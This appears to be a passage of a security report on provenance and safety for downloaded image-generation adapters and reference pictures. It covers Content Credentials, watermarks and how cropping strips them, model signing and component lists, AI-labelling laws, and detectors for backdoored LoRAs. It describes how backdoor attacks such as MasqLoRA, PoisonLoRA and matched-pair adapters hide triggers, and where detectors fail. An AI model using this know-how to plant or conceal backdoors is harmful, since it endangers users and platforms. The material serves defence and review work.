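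An attacker could slightly alter a museum's signed photo of a painting, as with the altered paintings described earlier. If the museum's manifest is still attached, the hash no longer matches and the validator reports the change. But if the attacker made the change in an editing program that signs its output, the picture would have a new, valid manifest. The new manifest might list the museum's photo as an ingredient and record an edit, just as it would if someone had brightened the photo.

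C2PA's principles say that the standard should judge only whether a provenance record is well formed, untampered and attached to the right file, not whether the history it describes is good or bad. TV Technology notes that a valid manifest doesn't prove that every assertion in it is accurate or that the picture was unaltered before it was first signed.

A trusted device can sign a false record. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could use a file from another camera as one of its layers, and it signed the combined picture as its own. The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera applied it to a picture that should not have been signed. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates issued for it. Revoking them also affected photographers who had used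 the service honestly.

An ingredient list could also help when an agent has combined several pictures from the web and the result is unwanted, because the user could at least see which ones to test. The generator would have to keep the references' hashes or credentials, and the standard does not require developers to support Content Credentials.

### How credentials get lost, and what watermarks add

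A manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the manifest, and many websites discard metadata when they resize or compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

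One video on eight sites can't show how often Content Credentials survive uploading, and neither can the platforms' totals. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, but this figure combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks, creators' own labels and other tools. It also doesn't show how many items arrived with credentials or lost them on the way.

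An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive some of the changes that remove a manifest. It can hold an identifier that lets a validator find a copy of the lost manifest in an online database. C2PA calls this link a soft binding. A soft binding can also use a fingerprint, a code calculated from a picture's appearance that stays nearly the same after small changes. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

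Cropping can make a watermark undetectable. According to a press release from the detection company AI or Not (2026), Reuters tested 40 pictures from Meta's Muse Image generator in July 2026. Meta's tool recognised all 40 originals but only 18 of the cropped versions (45%; 95% confidence interval about 31% to 60%). Meta had designed the watermark to survive cropping, but told Reuters that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

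AI or Not's own test gave a similar result. Meta's tool recognised 98.1% of 103 untouched pictures and 35.3% of 102 that AI or Not had cropped or altered. Among the altered pictures, it recognised 62.0% of portraits, food and objects but 9.6% of landscapes and scenes. AI or Not sells a competing detector and chose the alterations, so the Reuters test is better evidence. Neither test measures how often ordinary cropping on the web removes a watermark, because that depends on how much of the picture people cut off.

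Watermarks can also make genuine photos appear AI-made. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on labelling AI content, describes how someone could pass a real photo through a generator that returns it unchanged except for a watermark.

Microsoft researchers examined 60 combinations of manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 gave what they call "high-confidence authentication". *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, published by The Decoder, reports that these 20 needed either a valid manifest that matched the picture or a watermark that led to one in external storage. The figure is a share of evidence combinations, so it doesn't mean that a third of online pictures can pass the check.

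A watermark may not reveal that a reference image has been altered, because it has to tolerate small changes such as compression, and the attack also consists of small changes. A watermark that survived the attack would lead the validator to the museum's genuine manifest, even though the pixels had been changed. The hard binding would reveal the difference, but it would also fail after harmless compression. Someone who needs the original should therefore use the recovered manifest to find the museum's own file and download that.

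### What a missing credential means

Most pictures on the web have no credentials, so their absence is almost no evidence of an attack. Suppose that 1% of honest pictures have credentials, that malicious pictures never do, and that one picture in 10,000 is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture without credentials is malicious is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.99) ≈ 1 in 9,900

The missing credential barely changes the original estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that the picture is harmful. If 90% of harmless pictures had credentials, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000. That would justify a closer look, but nearly all the pictures without credentials would still be harmless.

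A missing credential means more when the supposed source signs everything it publishes. If a museum signs all its photos, an unsigned copy of one must have passed through some other program or website. The user could get the signed original from the museum.

Some people have good reasons to remove credentials. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later wants to send incriminating footage to journalists anonymously, but the provenance data could identify her. A site that rejected every picture without credentials would exclude people like her, along with most ordinary users.

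### Pinning and signing an adapter

Content Credentials mainly describe media. People who download adapters can start with a simpler safeguard called pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a file instead of the newest. Hugging Face gives every change to a repository its own identifier, and download programs accept that identifier in place of the usual "main", which points to the latest version. On Civitai, a user can record a file's SHA256 hash and check each download against it.

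Pinning protects against later changes. Users who had pinned the first version of the malicious GGUF models described earlier would not have received the harmful chat template, although they would still have had the hidden Windows program. Pinning a flawed version also prevents users from receiving the fix.

A signature adds evidence of who published the version. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced that the tool could sign models of any format or size. It hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. One signature can cover the weights, the settings and any Python code, and verification fails if any of these files later changes. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's documentation, verification checks the signature,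 then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

Authors can sign with their own keys, a certificate or Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online account such as an email address. Sigstore records every signing in a public log whose entries cannot be changed or deleted, so authors can watch for signatures somebody else has made in their name.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users verifying a model signed through Sigstore have to enter the identity they expect. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter and published its signing identity, checking the fake one against that identity would have failed. With a hobbyist's first adapter, the user may know the author's identity only from the download page, so a match proves little. A match on the second adapter is more useful because it can show that both came from the same account.

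A signature from a trusted identity shows that nobody has tampered with the model since it was signed. *model-signing 1.1.1* suggests that this protection goes back to training, but an author could download a poisoned adapter, rename it and sign it, or an intruder could alter the weights before an honest author signs them.

Companies have been the most visible users of model signing. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OpenSSF tool, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue as an adopter. That is a company's own catalogue, so its adoption is weak evidence about sites where strangers upload adapters. Hugging Face can mark a change to a repository as verified if its author signed it, but signing is optional. The main items in Civitai's version records include hashes but no author's signature. There seems to be no public count of signed image adapters, but a user who accepted only signed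 ones would probably have to reject nearly every adapter available.

### What happens when two signed adapters are merged

Suppose Ana publishes a watercolour adapter and Ben publishes one that draws a knight. Each signs their own file. Chloe checks both signatures, then merges the adapters, with Ana's at full strength and Ben's at half. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| File | SHA256 | Valid signature |
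|---|---|---|
| Ana's watercolour adapter | 7a1e… | Ana's |
| Ben's knight adapter | 03bc… | Ben's |
| Chloe's merged adapter | c41f… | None until Chloe signs it |

The merged file has new weights and therefore a new hash, so neither Ana's nor Ben's signature covers it. Copying their signatures into Chloe's repository wouldn't help, because each matches only its original file. If Chloe signs the new file, the signature proves that the holder of her key approved it, but doesn't by itself record what went into it.

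She can record this in a component list, often called a bill of materials. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software, now also cover AI models. In SPDX, an author can link a model to the data used to train it and to the models it came from. CycloneDX has a section for the training datasets and another, called the pedigree, for a component's ancestors. Chloe's entry in CycloneDX could include:

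```
{"type": "machine-learning-model",
 "name": "watercolour-knight",
 "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c41f…"}],
 "pedigree": {
   "ancestors": [
     {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "watercolour",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7a1e…"}]},
     {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "knight",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "03bc…"}]}],
   "notes": "watercolour at 1.0, knight at 0.5"}}
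```

She could also name the base model and copy the training data descriptions from Ana's and Ben's lists, if they had published any. She should sign the list together with the weights, since otherwise anyone could edit it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind.

The list would be most useful if a researcher later found a problem, such as a backdoor, in Ana's adapter. Anyone could then search component lists for its hash, 7a1e…, and find Chloe's merge. Without the list, a search for the hash would find only exact copies of Ana's file.

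Chloe could still make a mistake or leave out a third adapter. But because she named the parents and their strengths, someone with both original files could repeat the merge. Using the same software and settings should produce the same weights. Slightly different rounding might change the hash, but the weights would remain very close. A larger difference would show that her list was wrong or incomplete.

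All this depends on people publishing the information, and the surveys described earlier suggest that few do. A better format won't recover facts that an author never disclosed, so most merged adapters will probably continue to circulate without a usable component list.

### Inferring a model's parents from its weights

If no one recorded a merged adapter's parents, someone may still be able to identify them from its weights. A single weight isn't enough, but someone who has the likely parents can use many weights together to determine whether they were merged.

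For example, suppose Ana's adapter changes three weights by 0.01, 0.04 and −0.02, and Ben's changes the same weights by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05. The merged adapter changes them by 0.02, 0.035 and 0.005. If a and b are the strengths of the two parents, then

0.01a + 0.02b = 0.02
0.04a − 0.01b = 0.035
−0.02a + 0.05b = 0.005

The first two equations give a = 1 and b = 0.5, and these values also satisfy the third. A real layer has far more than three weights, so a good fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If Chloe had added an adapter that the investigator didn't have, no values of a and b would fit all the equations, and the investigator would know that something was missing but not what it was.

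This test needs a short list of suspects. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) starts with a larger collection of models and works out a family tree. The method compares complete models, including ones that somebody has already merged with a LoRA. If a parent has weights W and its child has W + BA, the difference between them is BA, whose rank is at most r. Two children of the same parent differ by

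(W + B₁A₁) − (W + B₂A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

which can have a rank of up to 2r. A low-rank difference therefore suggests a parent and child, while a higher rank suggests two siblings.

In a test on 105 models from five family trees, with LoRAs of different ranks, the method reached an accuracy of 1.00. When the researchers ignored rank and used an ordinary measure of distance between the weights, accuracy fell to 0.78. These results are for a prepared collection, and many parent models would be missing from a public repository. A tree also gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent Chloe's merge correctly.

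Some services let people use a model but keep its weights private. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers the lineage of language models without their weights, using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model fit its training examples unusually well, and models later fine-tuned from it partly inherit this fit. The researchers tested the method on 25 family trees of models. Image generators don't assign probabilities to words, so the method would need adapting to work on them.

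### What the laws require

California has the most direct rules on how platforms handle provenance data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it. Platforms also must not knowingly remove certain provenance data or digital signatures, as far as technically feasible. The rules cover social media, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million monthly users.

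This could help people who collect reference images, since more pictures might keep their credentials. But the ban on removal protects only signatures and data that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user, so a platform could still remove a photographer's name from the metadata. The law also exempts smaller sites and can't restore credentials that a picture lost before it reached the platform.

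Under a separate rule in AB 853, which takes effect on the same date, sites that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required disclosures in its output. The law defines a generative AI system as one that can generate synthetic content. A LoRA can't generate anything without a base model, so it may fall outside the definition, but a base model with a LoRA merged into it fits much better. The text doesn't mention adapters, and a court could read it differently.

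The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, now requires providers to include hidden disclosures in pictures, video and audio, as far as technically feasible, that identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. The act originally covered only providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users, but Senate Bill 1000 removed that threshold when the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). A hobbyist who publishes a complete merged model may therefore have duties that previously applied only to large companies.

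The developer of the base model might not have to check what others do with it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that, under the June 2026 version of Senate Bill 1000, providers did not have to monitor how licensees used or modified their systems.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate pictures, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. People who use such systems professionally must also disclose deepfakes. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for the marking duty on systems already on the market. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that California timed its own act to start when the European rules did. Unlike California's AB 853, Article 50 doesn't require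 platforms to keep the marks on pictures that users upload.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, and according to the act's introduction, a model becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. An adapter file on its own is therefore unlikely to qualify, but a hosted service that uses the adapter to generate pictures would. The act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't remove the Article 50 duty.

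The closest European rule on a model's own origins separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on this duty only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A LoRA that takes a few minutes to train on a home computer uses far less, so its author doesn't have to name the training pictures under this rule. Neither Article 50 nor AB 853 requires someone who merges adapters to name the adapters they combined.

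## Testing and review before an adapter or picture is used

An adapter can have a valid signature and a complete component list and still contain a backdoor. Testers can look for one by generating pictures with the adapter, comparing the adapted model with its base model, or examining the weights for signs of tampering. They can judge how well a method works by its detection rate (the share of poisoned items it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

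### Generating pictures from many prompts

The most direct test is to load the adapter, generate pictures from many prompts and look at them. If a hijacked word appears in one prompt in 100, a tester needs about 300 random prompts for a 95% chance of including it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A secret string would almost never appear in random prompts, so the tester needs a way to search for it.

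Chen and colleagues tried one in *Customization under Fire*. Their program starts with 20 prompts of up to three tokens each, drawn from common English words and from tags in the adapter's metadata. For each prompt it generates ten pictures with the base model alone and ten with the adapter loaded, then calculates a score:

F = tanh(1.3 D_base − 1.5 D_adapter + 1 − S)

D measures how much the pictures in a set differ from one another, and S measures how closely the two sets resemble each other. The score is high if the base model draws varied pictures while the adapted model keeps drawing nearly the same picture, one unlike the base model's. The program keeps the best prompts, changes some of their words and repeats the process for 200 rounds.

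The search took more than 24 hours on a data-centre graphics card and found neither of the two triggers. One prompt it found, "recovery, beating, statistics", made the web-address adapter draw fragments of text resembling an address. For the Nike adapter, the best prompt produced only people in casual, sporty clothes. Chen and colleagues count both results as signs of a backdoor, but they tested two poisoned versions of one adapter and report no clean adapter for comparison. A strong style adapter also makes pictures more alike and less like the base model's, so a clean one might score highly too.

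### Screening prompts during use

A hosted service can instead check each prompt as a user enters it. This doesn't show in advance whether an adapter is safe, but it could stop the hidden picture when somebody uses the trigger. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method of this kind. It uses attention maps, which show how strongly each token affects each part of the picture. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps, but *T2IShield* found that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own.

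T2IShield measures this in two ways. The simpler one calculates how far the maps lie from their average,

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

where M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, M̄ is the average and L is the number of tokens. It flags the prompt if F is below 2.5. The other compares how the maps vary together and learns from labelled examples where to draw the line.

The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts. The triggers differed from those in the training examples. The simpler method had an average F1 score of 86.5% across two attacks, and the other had 88.9%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger.

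The results behind these averages vary widely by attack. Against VillanDiffusion, which Wang and colleagues trained into LoRAs, the better method caught 95.0% of triggered prompts with a precision of 80.2%. They don't report false-alarm rates, but if half the prompts in that test were harmless, the method wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones, and the simpler method about 49%. Blocking that many ordinary prompts would probably drive customers away from a service.

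After flagging a prompt, T2IShield searches for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half, generating a picture from each half and keeping the half that still produces the suspicious picture. This takes about 39 seconds. It can then edit the text encoder so that the trigger has no effect, which cut the attacks' average success rate from 97% to 1%.

*PEPPER* (2025) points out that T2IShield can't detect EvilEdit or textual-inversion backdoors, because they don't produce the similarity between maps that it looks for. Another method, UFID, varies the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously alike. A third approach changes letters or words in the prompt to break the trigger. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this often prevents the hidden picture but doesn't reveal whether there was a trigger. *Trigger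 without Trace* (2025) notes that changing the prompt this way also badly damages ordinary pictures.

In an appendix to *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared five later prompt-screening methods with their own, TS-I. They tested every method on the same 500 triggered and 500 harmless prompts for each of 15 attack settings. The table shows detection rates for the four settings that used MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA adapters, and the average false-alarm rate across all 15.

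| Method | MasqLoRA, objects | MasqLoRA, styles | PoisonLoRA, everyday word | PoisonLoRA, secret string | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 52.4% | 94.6% | 4.2% | 47.0% | 10.29% |
| SET | 17.8% | 23.6% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 8.44% |
| DAA-I | 4.6% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 5.77% |
| DAA-S | 5.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 5.37% |
| GrainPS | 12.4% | 89.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 11.09% |
| TS-I | 69.0% | 75.6% | 100% | 100% | 3.65% |

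Some of these results are no better than guessing. When an everyday word triggered PoisonLoRA, NaviT2I flagged 4.2% of the triggered prompts but 7.6% of the harmless ones. TS-I did best overall, but its developers ran the comparison. TS-I was weaker on MasqLoRA because the adapters' advertised trigger words also produce a strong response, so the hidden trigger stands out less.

### Comparing the adapted model with its base

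MasqLoRA hides its backdoor by moving the meaning of a phrase such as "cool car", and Lyu and colleagues suggest looking for that movement. Their semantic probing takes a pair of phrases and measures how similar they are with and without the adapter:

change = cos(T("car"), T("cool car")) − cos(T′("car"), T′("cool car"))

If the cosine similarity is 0.95 with the original text encoder, a clean car adapter might lower it to 0.93, a change of 0.02, while a backdoored one might lower it to 0.40, a change of 0.55. These numbers are invented, but Lyu and colleagues observed such a sharp drop with backdoored adapters in both the text encoder and the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

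The test takes little compute, since the text-encoder part needs no pictures. But Lyu and colleagues demonstrated it only on their own attack and give no detection or false-alarm rate. The tester also has to guess which pairs to compare. The researchers assume attackers will prefer common words. On that assumption, "cool", "red" and "new" would be sensible choices for a car adapter, but they wouldn't help find a secret string.

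TokenScanner removes the guesswork by trying every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. Liu and Zhang place each token in four simple prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and calculate how strongly the adapter reacts:

response = ‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖

Here h is the vector of the token's features, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices in a cross-attention layer. The scanner takes the median over the layers and prompts. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the scanner measures how much this changes each token's features.

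A word that appeared often in the poisoned training captions tends to produce an unusually strong response, as do a few related words. The scanner therefore divides the total response of the top five tokens by that of the top 20. If all 20 responses were equal, this ratio would be 0.25. If the first five were ten times as strong as the other 15, it would be 50/65, or 0.77. Ordinary adapters also respond to their advertised words, so the scanner flags an adapter if its ratio is unusually high compared with those of clean adapters.

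The main test used 840 backdoored LoRAs, covering seven attack settings, and 840 popular public ones that Liu and Zhang assumed were clean. The scanner caught 811 of the backdoored files (96.55%) and flagged 92 of the public ones (10.95%). It caught all the MasqLoRA files, all the PoisonLoRA files that used a secret string, 95.83% of the PoisonLoRA files that used an everyday word, and 80% of the VillanDiffusion files. The false-alarm rate largely reflects the threshold, which the team set so that about 10% of its clean reference files would exceed it. A higher threshold reduced false alarms to 5.24% and detection to 84.29%.

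A scan takes at most 3.4 seconds, not counting the time to load the model, and produces a list of suspicious words. The top five words included at least part of the trigger for 99.4% of the backdoored files. A reviewer can try those words as prompts and look at the images the adapter produces, which is much faster than the 24-hour search.

The main limitation is again that nearly all the tests used one base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and Zhang also tried two newer designs, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with four triggers. The scanner worked well except with one secret string, which produced strong responses from more than 900 related tokens. They restored detection by raising the number of top tokens from 5 to 1,000, but a reviewer who didn't already know about the backdoor would have had no reason to do this. The scanner would probably also miss a matched pair of adapters, which has no trigger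 word.

### Classifying the weights

A classifier learns from examples of clean and poisoned adapters, then sorts new files by their weights without running the model. Chen and colleagues tested one called PEFTGuard on PoisonLoRA. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned LoRAs, then tested it on two sets of 100 files, each half clean and half poisoned. The poisoned files in one set hid content the classifier had seen in training, and those in the other hid new content.

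All but one version of PEFTGuard caught every poisoned file in both tests. The exception, which used only the query matrices, caught none. The others were only 76% to 84% accurate with familiar content and 62% to 78% with new content. All their errors were false alarms, which works out at 32% to 48% of clean files in the first test and 44% to 76% in the second. These results suggest that new content increases false alarms rather than helping poisoned files avoid detection, although Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably avoid detection by choosing new content.

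Results for language models look much better. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the pattern of its weight changes. A simple classifier then distinguished backdoored from clean adapters with 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation on adapters for one small model, using little more than the size of the weight changes.

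A scanner can get a perfect score by detecting a difference unrelated to backdoors. Liu and Zhang found that scores based on size rise with the amount of training data. One such score flagged every VillanDiffusion file, partly because those files came from much larger training sets than the public ones. To check their own scanner for this error, they trained clean adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, and it flagged none of them. The false alarms among public adapters therefore seem to come from the varied ways people train them, which a laboratory collection can't fully reproduce.

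None of these detectors seems to have been tested against an attacker who knew how it worked and trained an adapter to evade it. Chen and colleagues call their prompt search an "adaptive defence", but they mean that they adapted the search to the attack. The closest test is *Trigger without Trace*, which discusses T2IShield and UFID and then proposes a stealthier attack on base models. In Liu and Zhang's comparison, NaviT2I caught 37.8% of prompts containing that attack's trigger, and TS-I caught all of them. However, the attack is older than TS-I, so it was not designed to evade that method.

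### Why most flagged files would be harmless

Nobody knows how many public adapters contain backdoors. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 uploads do, and that a platform's detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean files, a much lower false-alarm rate than TokenScanner's on public adapters. On average, the detector would sort the files as follows.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
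| Flagged | 9.5 | 999.9 | About 1,010 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 98,990.1 | About 98,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged files are poisoned. If the platform deleted every flagged file, it would remove about 1,000 harmless adapters to stop nine or ten poisoned ones. At TokenScanner's measured rates, the platform would flag almost 11,000 files, about ten of them poisoned.

For half the flagged files to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A test with 840 clean files can't establish a rate that low. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.36%, or 1 in 280.

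The detector is still useful for deciding which files to examine first. A reviewer who made 100 pictures for each of the 1,010 flagged files, using the words the detector found suspicious, would make about 101,000 pictures. Wang and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per picture on a home graphics card, so this would take one card roughly 16 days. Doing the same for every upload would take more than four years.

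False alarms matter less to a user who wants only one adapter than to the platform, because the user can usually try another. At TokenScanner's false-alarm rate, a user who rejected every flagged file would lose about one harmless adapter in nine.

### A review procedure for a small studio

Suppose a small studio wants to use one downloaded adapter and three pictures from the web. Nobody seems to have tested a complete review procedure for this situation, so the evidence for each step covers only one attack route at a time. The estimates of staff time are rough.

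The studio should first record where each file came from, including the page address, uploader, date, licence, listed trigger words and SHA256 hash. If a picture has Content Credentials, someone should check them before anyone edits it, because editing will break the link between the credentials and the picture. For a painting or product photo, using the museum's or manufacturer's own copy avoids versions that a stranger has altered. The studio can't detect a backdoor from this record, but can use it to recognise a file that someone later reports. A reporter used a list of hashes in this way to identify thousands of renamed models on Hugging Face. The work takes a few minutes per file.

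Next, the studio should pin the adapter to one version and keep its own copy. This protects against an uploader who replaces a harmless file with a harmful one, as happened with the chat templates in the GGUF case. Pinning takes very little work, though someone has to watch for security fixes.

An adapter's file format mainly affects whether loading it can run code. The studio should download only the safetensors file and leave any scripts in the repository. The evidence for this step is strong because the safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function. If the adapter exists only as a pickle, the studio can reject it or convert it. Conversion has to take place on an isolated machine because it normally involves loading the pickle, which may run its code. The new file will have a different hash, and the studio should record both hashes. Rejecting every pickle would rule out some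 older adapters, while converting them doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights.

Staff should first load a file on a spare computer or virtual machine that has no network connection, saved passwords or client files. They can copy the base model and up-to-date software onto it beforehand. This limits the damage from a pickle, a malicious custom node or an unknown flaw in the loading program. On such a machine, for example, the pickle files in the test-lora-weights repository would have had no access to passwords and no way to contact anyone. Setting up the machine might take half a day. Harmful code may do nothing until it has a connection, so the studio should never treat an uneventful first run as a reason to move a pickle to an ordinary computer.

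Staff can then test the adapter for hidden behaviour. A reasonable plan is to take 300 prompts of the kind the studio expects to use and generate a picture from each in three ways, with the same starting noise:

1. with the base model alone
2. with the adapter
3. with the adapter and everything else the project will use, including one of the three reference pictures

The test produces 900 pictures, which takes about three and a half hours at 14 seconds each, plus an hour or two for someone to look at them. If staff see nothing suspicious when they run the adapter on 300 prompts, the studio can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar prompts would produce something they would notice. The result doesn't cover unusual prompts or changes too subtle to see.

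The third set is there to catch attacks like *LoRango*, which need a matched pair of adapters. That attack still succeeded 81% to 99% of the time when its developers changed the picture size, the adapters' strength or the number of denoising steps, so one realistic combination is likely to reveal it. The studio needs to repeat the test whenever it adds another adapter, but only for the combinations it will use. The test should also include a few pictures at a high scale factor, since a low one can hide a backdoor.

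If the adapter was made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a scan like TokenScanner's can suggest extra words to try. A studio that finds something wrong should usually choose another adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a suspect adapter by changing the direction of its weight changes, layer by layer. The method built each patch within 20 seconds and suppressed five kinds of backdoor on three models. However, a studio that can't find the trigger has no easy way to confirm that a repair worked. If an adapter appears to produce sexual images of children, staff should stop testing and report it, because generating more samples may be a crime.

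Staff should look at each of the three pictures at full size and with the contrast raised. A logo that differs from a plain background by only two steps out of 255 is invisible, but multiplying the contrast by 20 makes the difference 40 steps, which should be easy to see. They can then crop the picture to what the project needs, resize it and save it as a new JPEG without metadata. This removes any ComfyUI workflow text and may weaken an alteration aimed at the image encoder, though the evidence for the second benefit is indirect and mixed. The work takes a few minutes per picture and loses some fine detail. There is better evidence for using a more robust encoder, if the generator supports one, but it copies faces less accurately.

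A filter on the finished pictures can catch nudity or gore from any source, including a backdoor that the tests missed. Such filters miss some unsafe pictures, as the IP-Adapter experiments showed, and they won't catch a logo or a political symbol. Someone should therefore look at every picture before publication. This takes minutes for a studio that publishes 20 pictures a week, but a service that makes thousands a day for customers would have to rely mostly on the filter.

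Finally, the studio should log the prompt, starting noise, settings and file hashes for every picture it makes. If a researcher later finds a backdoor in the adapter, staff can search the log and recheck the affected pictures. At one kilobyte per entry, a log of 100,000 pictures takes up only 100 megabytes. The studio should also load the adapter as a separate file, not merge it into the base model, so that staff can delete it everywhere and replace it without rebuilding anything. The studio can't withdraw pictures that clients have already published, but it can tell the clients which ones to check.

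Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms do part of this work by testing adapters in isolation, tracing the history of merged files and scanning weights. A platform could run these checks once for everyone, but it would face the base-rate problem and wouldn't know which prompts and combinations each user plans to use.

### Training an adapter or buying one

The studio could avoid strangers' adapters by training its own. An ordinary LoRA can take about five minutes of computing, though collecting and captioning good pictures takes much longer. Training its own adapters removes the risk that an adapter's author has planted a backdoor or put code in the file. But the studio must then trust the training pictures, which may contain a hidden logo or show people who never agreed to the use of their images, and the training program, which strangers also wrote. The studio is safest if it trains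 on pictures it made or commissioned.

Buying from a known author takes less work. The studio gets someone who can answer questions about the training pictures, sign the file and replace it if a problem appears. It also avoids the free look-alikes of popular paid adapters that Chen and colleagues describe. But the studio then depends on the author's care in choosing training pictures and other people's adapters, and on the security of the author's account. A high price or a good reputation is not evidence that the weights are safe, so the studio should run the same tests on a bought adapter as on a free one.

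### Routes, measures and remaining risks

| Route | Main measures | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Reject the file, or convert it on an isolated machine | A flaw in the isolation or the loading program |
| Code in a repository or custom node | Download only the weights; update the software; install no new nodes | A harmful update to a node or library that the studio already uses |
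| Later replacement of a file | Pin the version; keep a copy and its hash | Faults already present in the pinned version |
| Backdoor with an everyday trigger word | Test with realistic prompts; scan the weights; look at pictures before publication | Rare words, and small logos that nobody notices |
| Backdoor with a secret string | Scan the weights; filter the outputs | New attacks and base models on which nobody has tested the scanner; a customer who knows the string |
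| Matched pair of adapters | Test the intended combination | An adapter that someone adds later without a new test |
| Altered reference image | Get the original publisher's copy; crop, resize and compress; use a robust encoder | An alteration that the attacker prepared to survive these changes |
| Writing or a faint logo in a reference image | Look at full size and with raised contrast; crop or repaint the background | A mark on the subject itself or on a busy background |
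| Altered training pictures | Use the studio's own pictures; look at the set together | A logo that appears in only a few pictures; an outside author's unknown training set |
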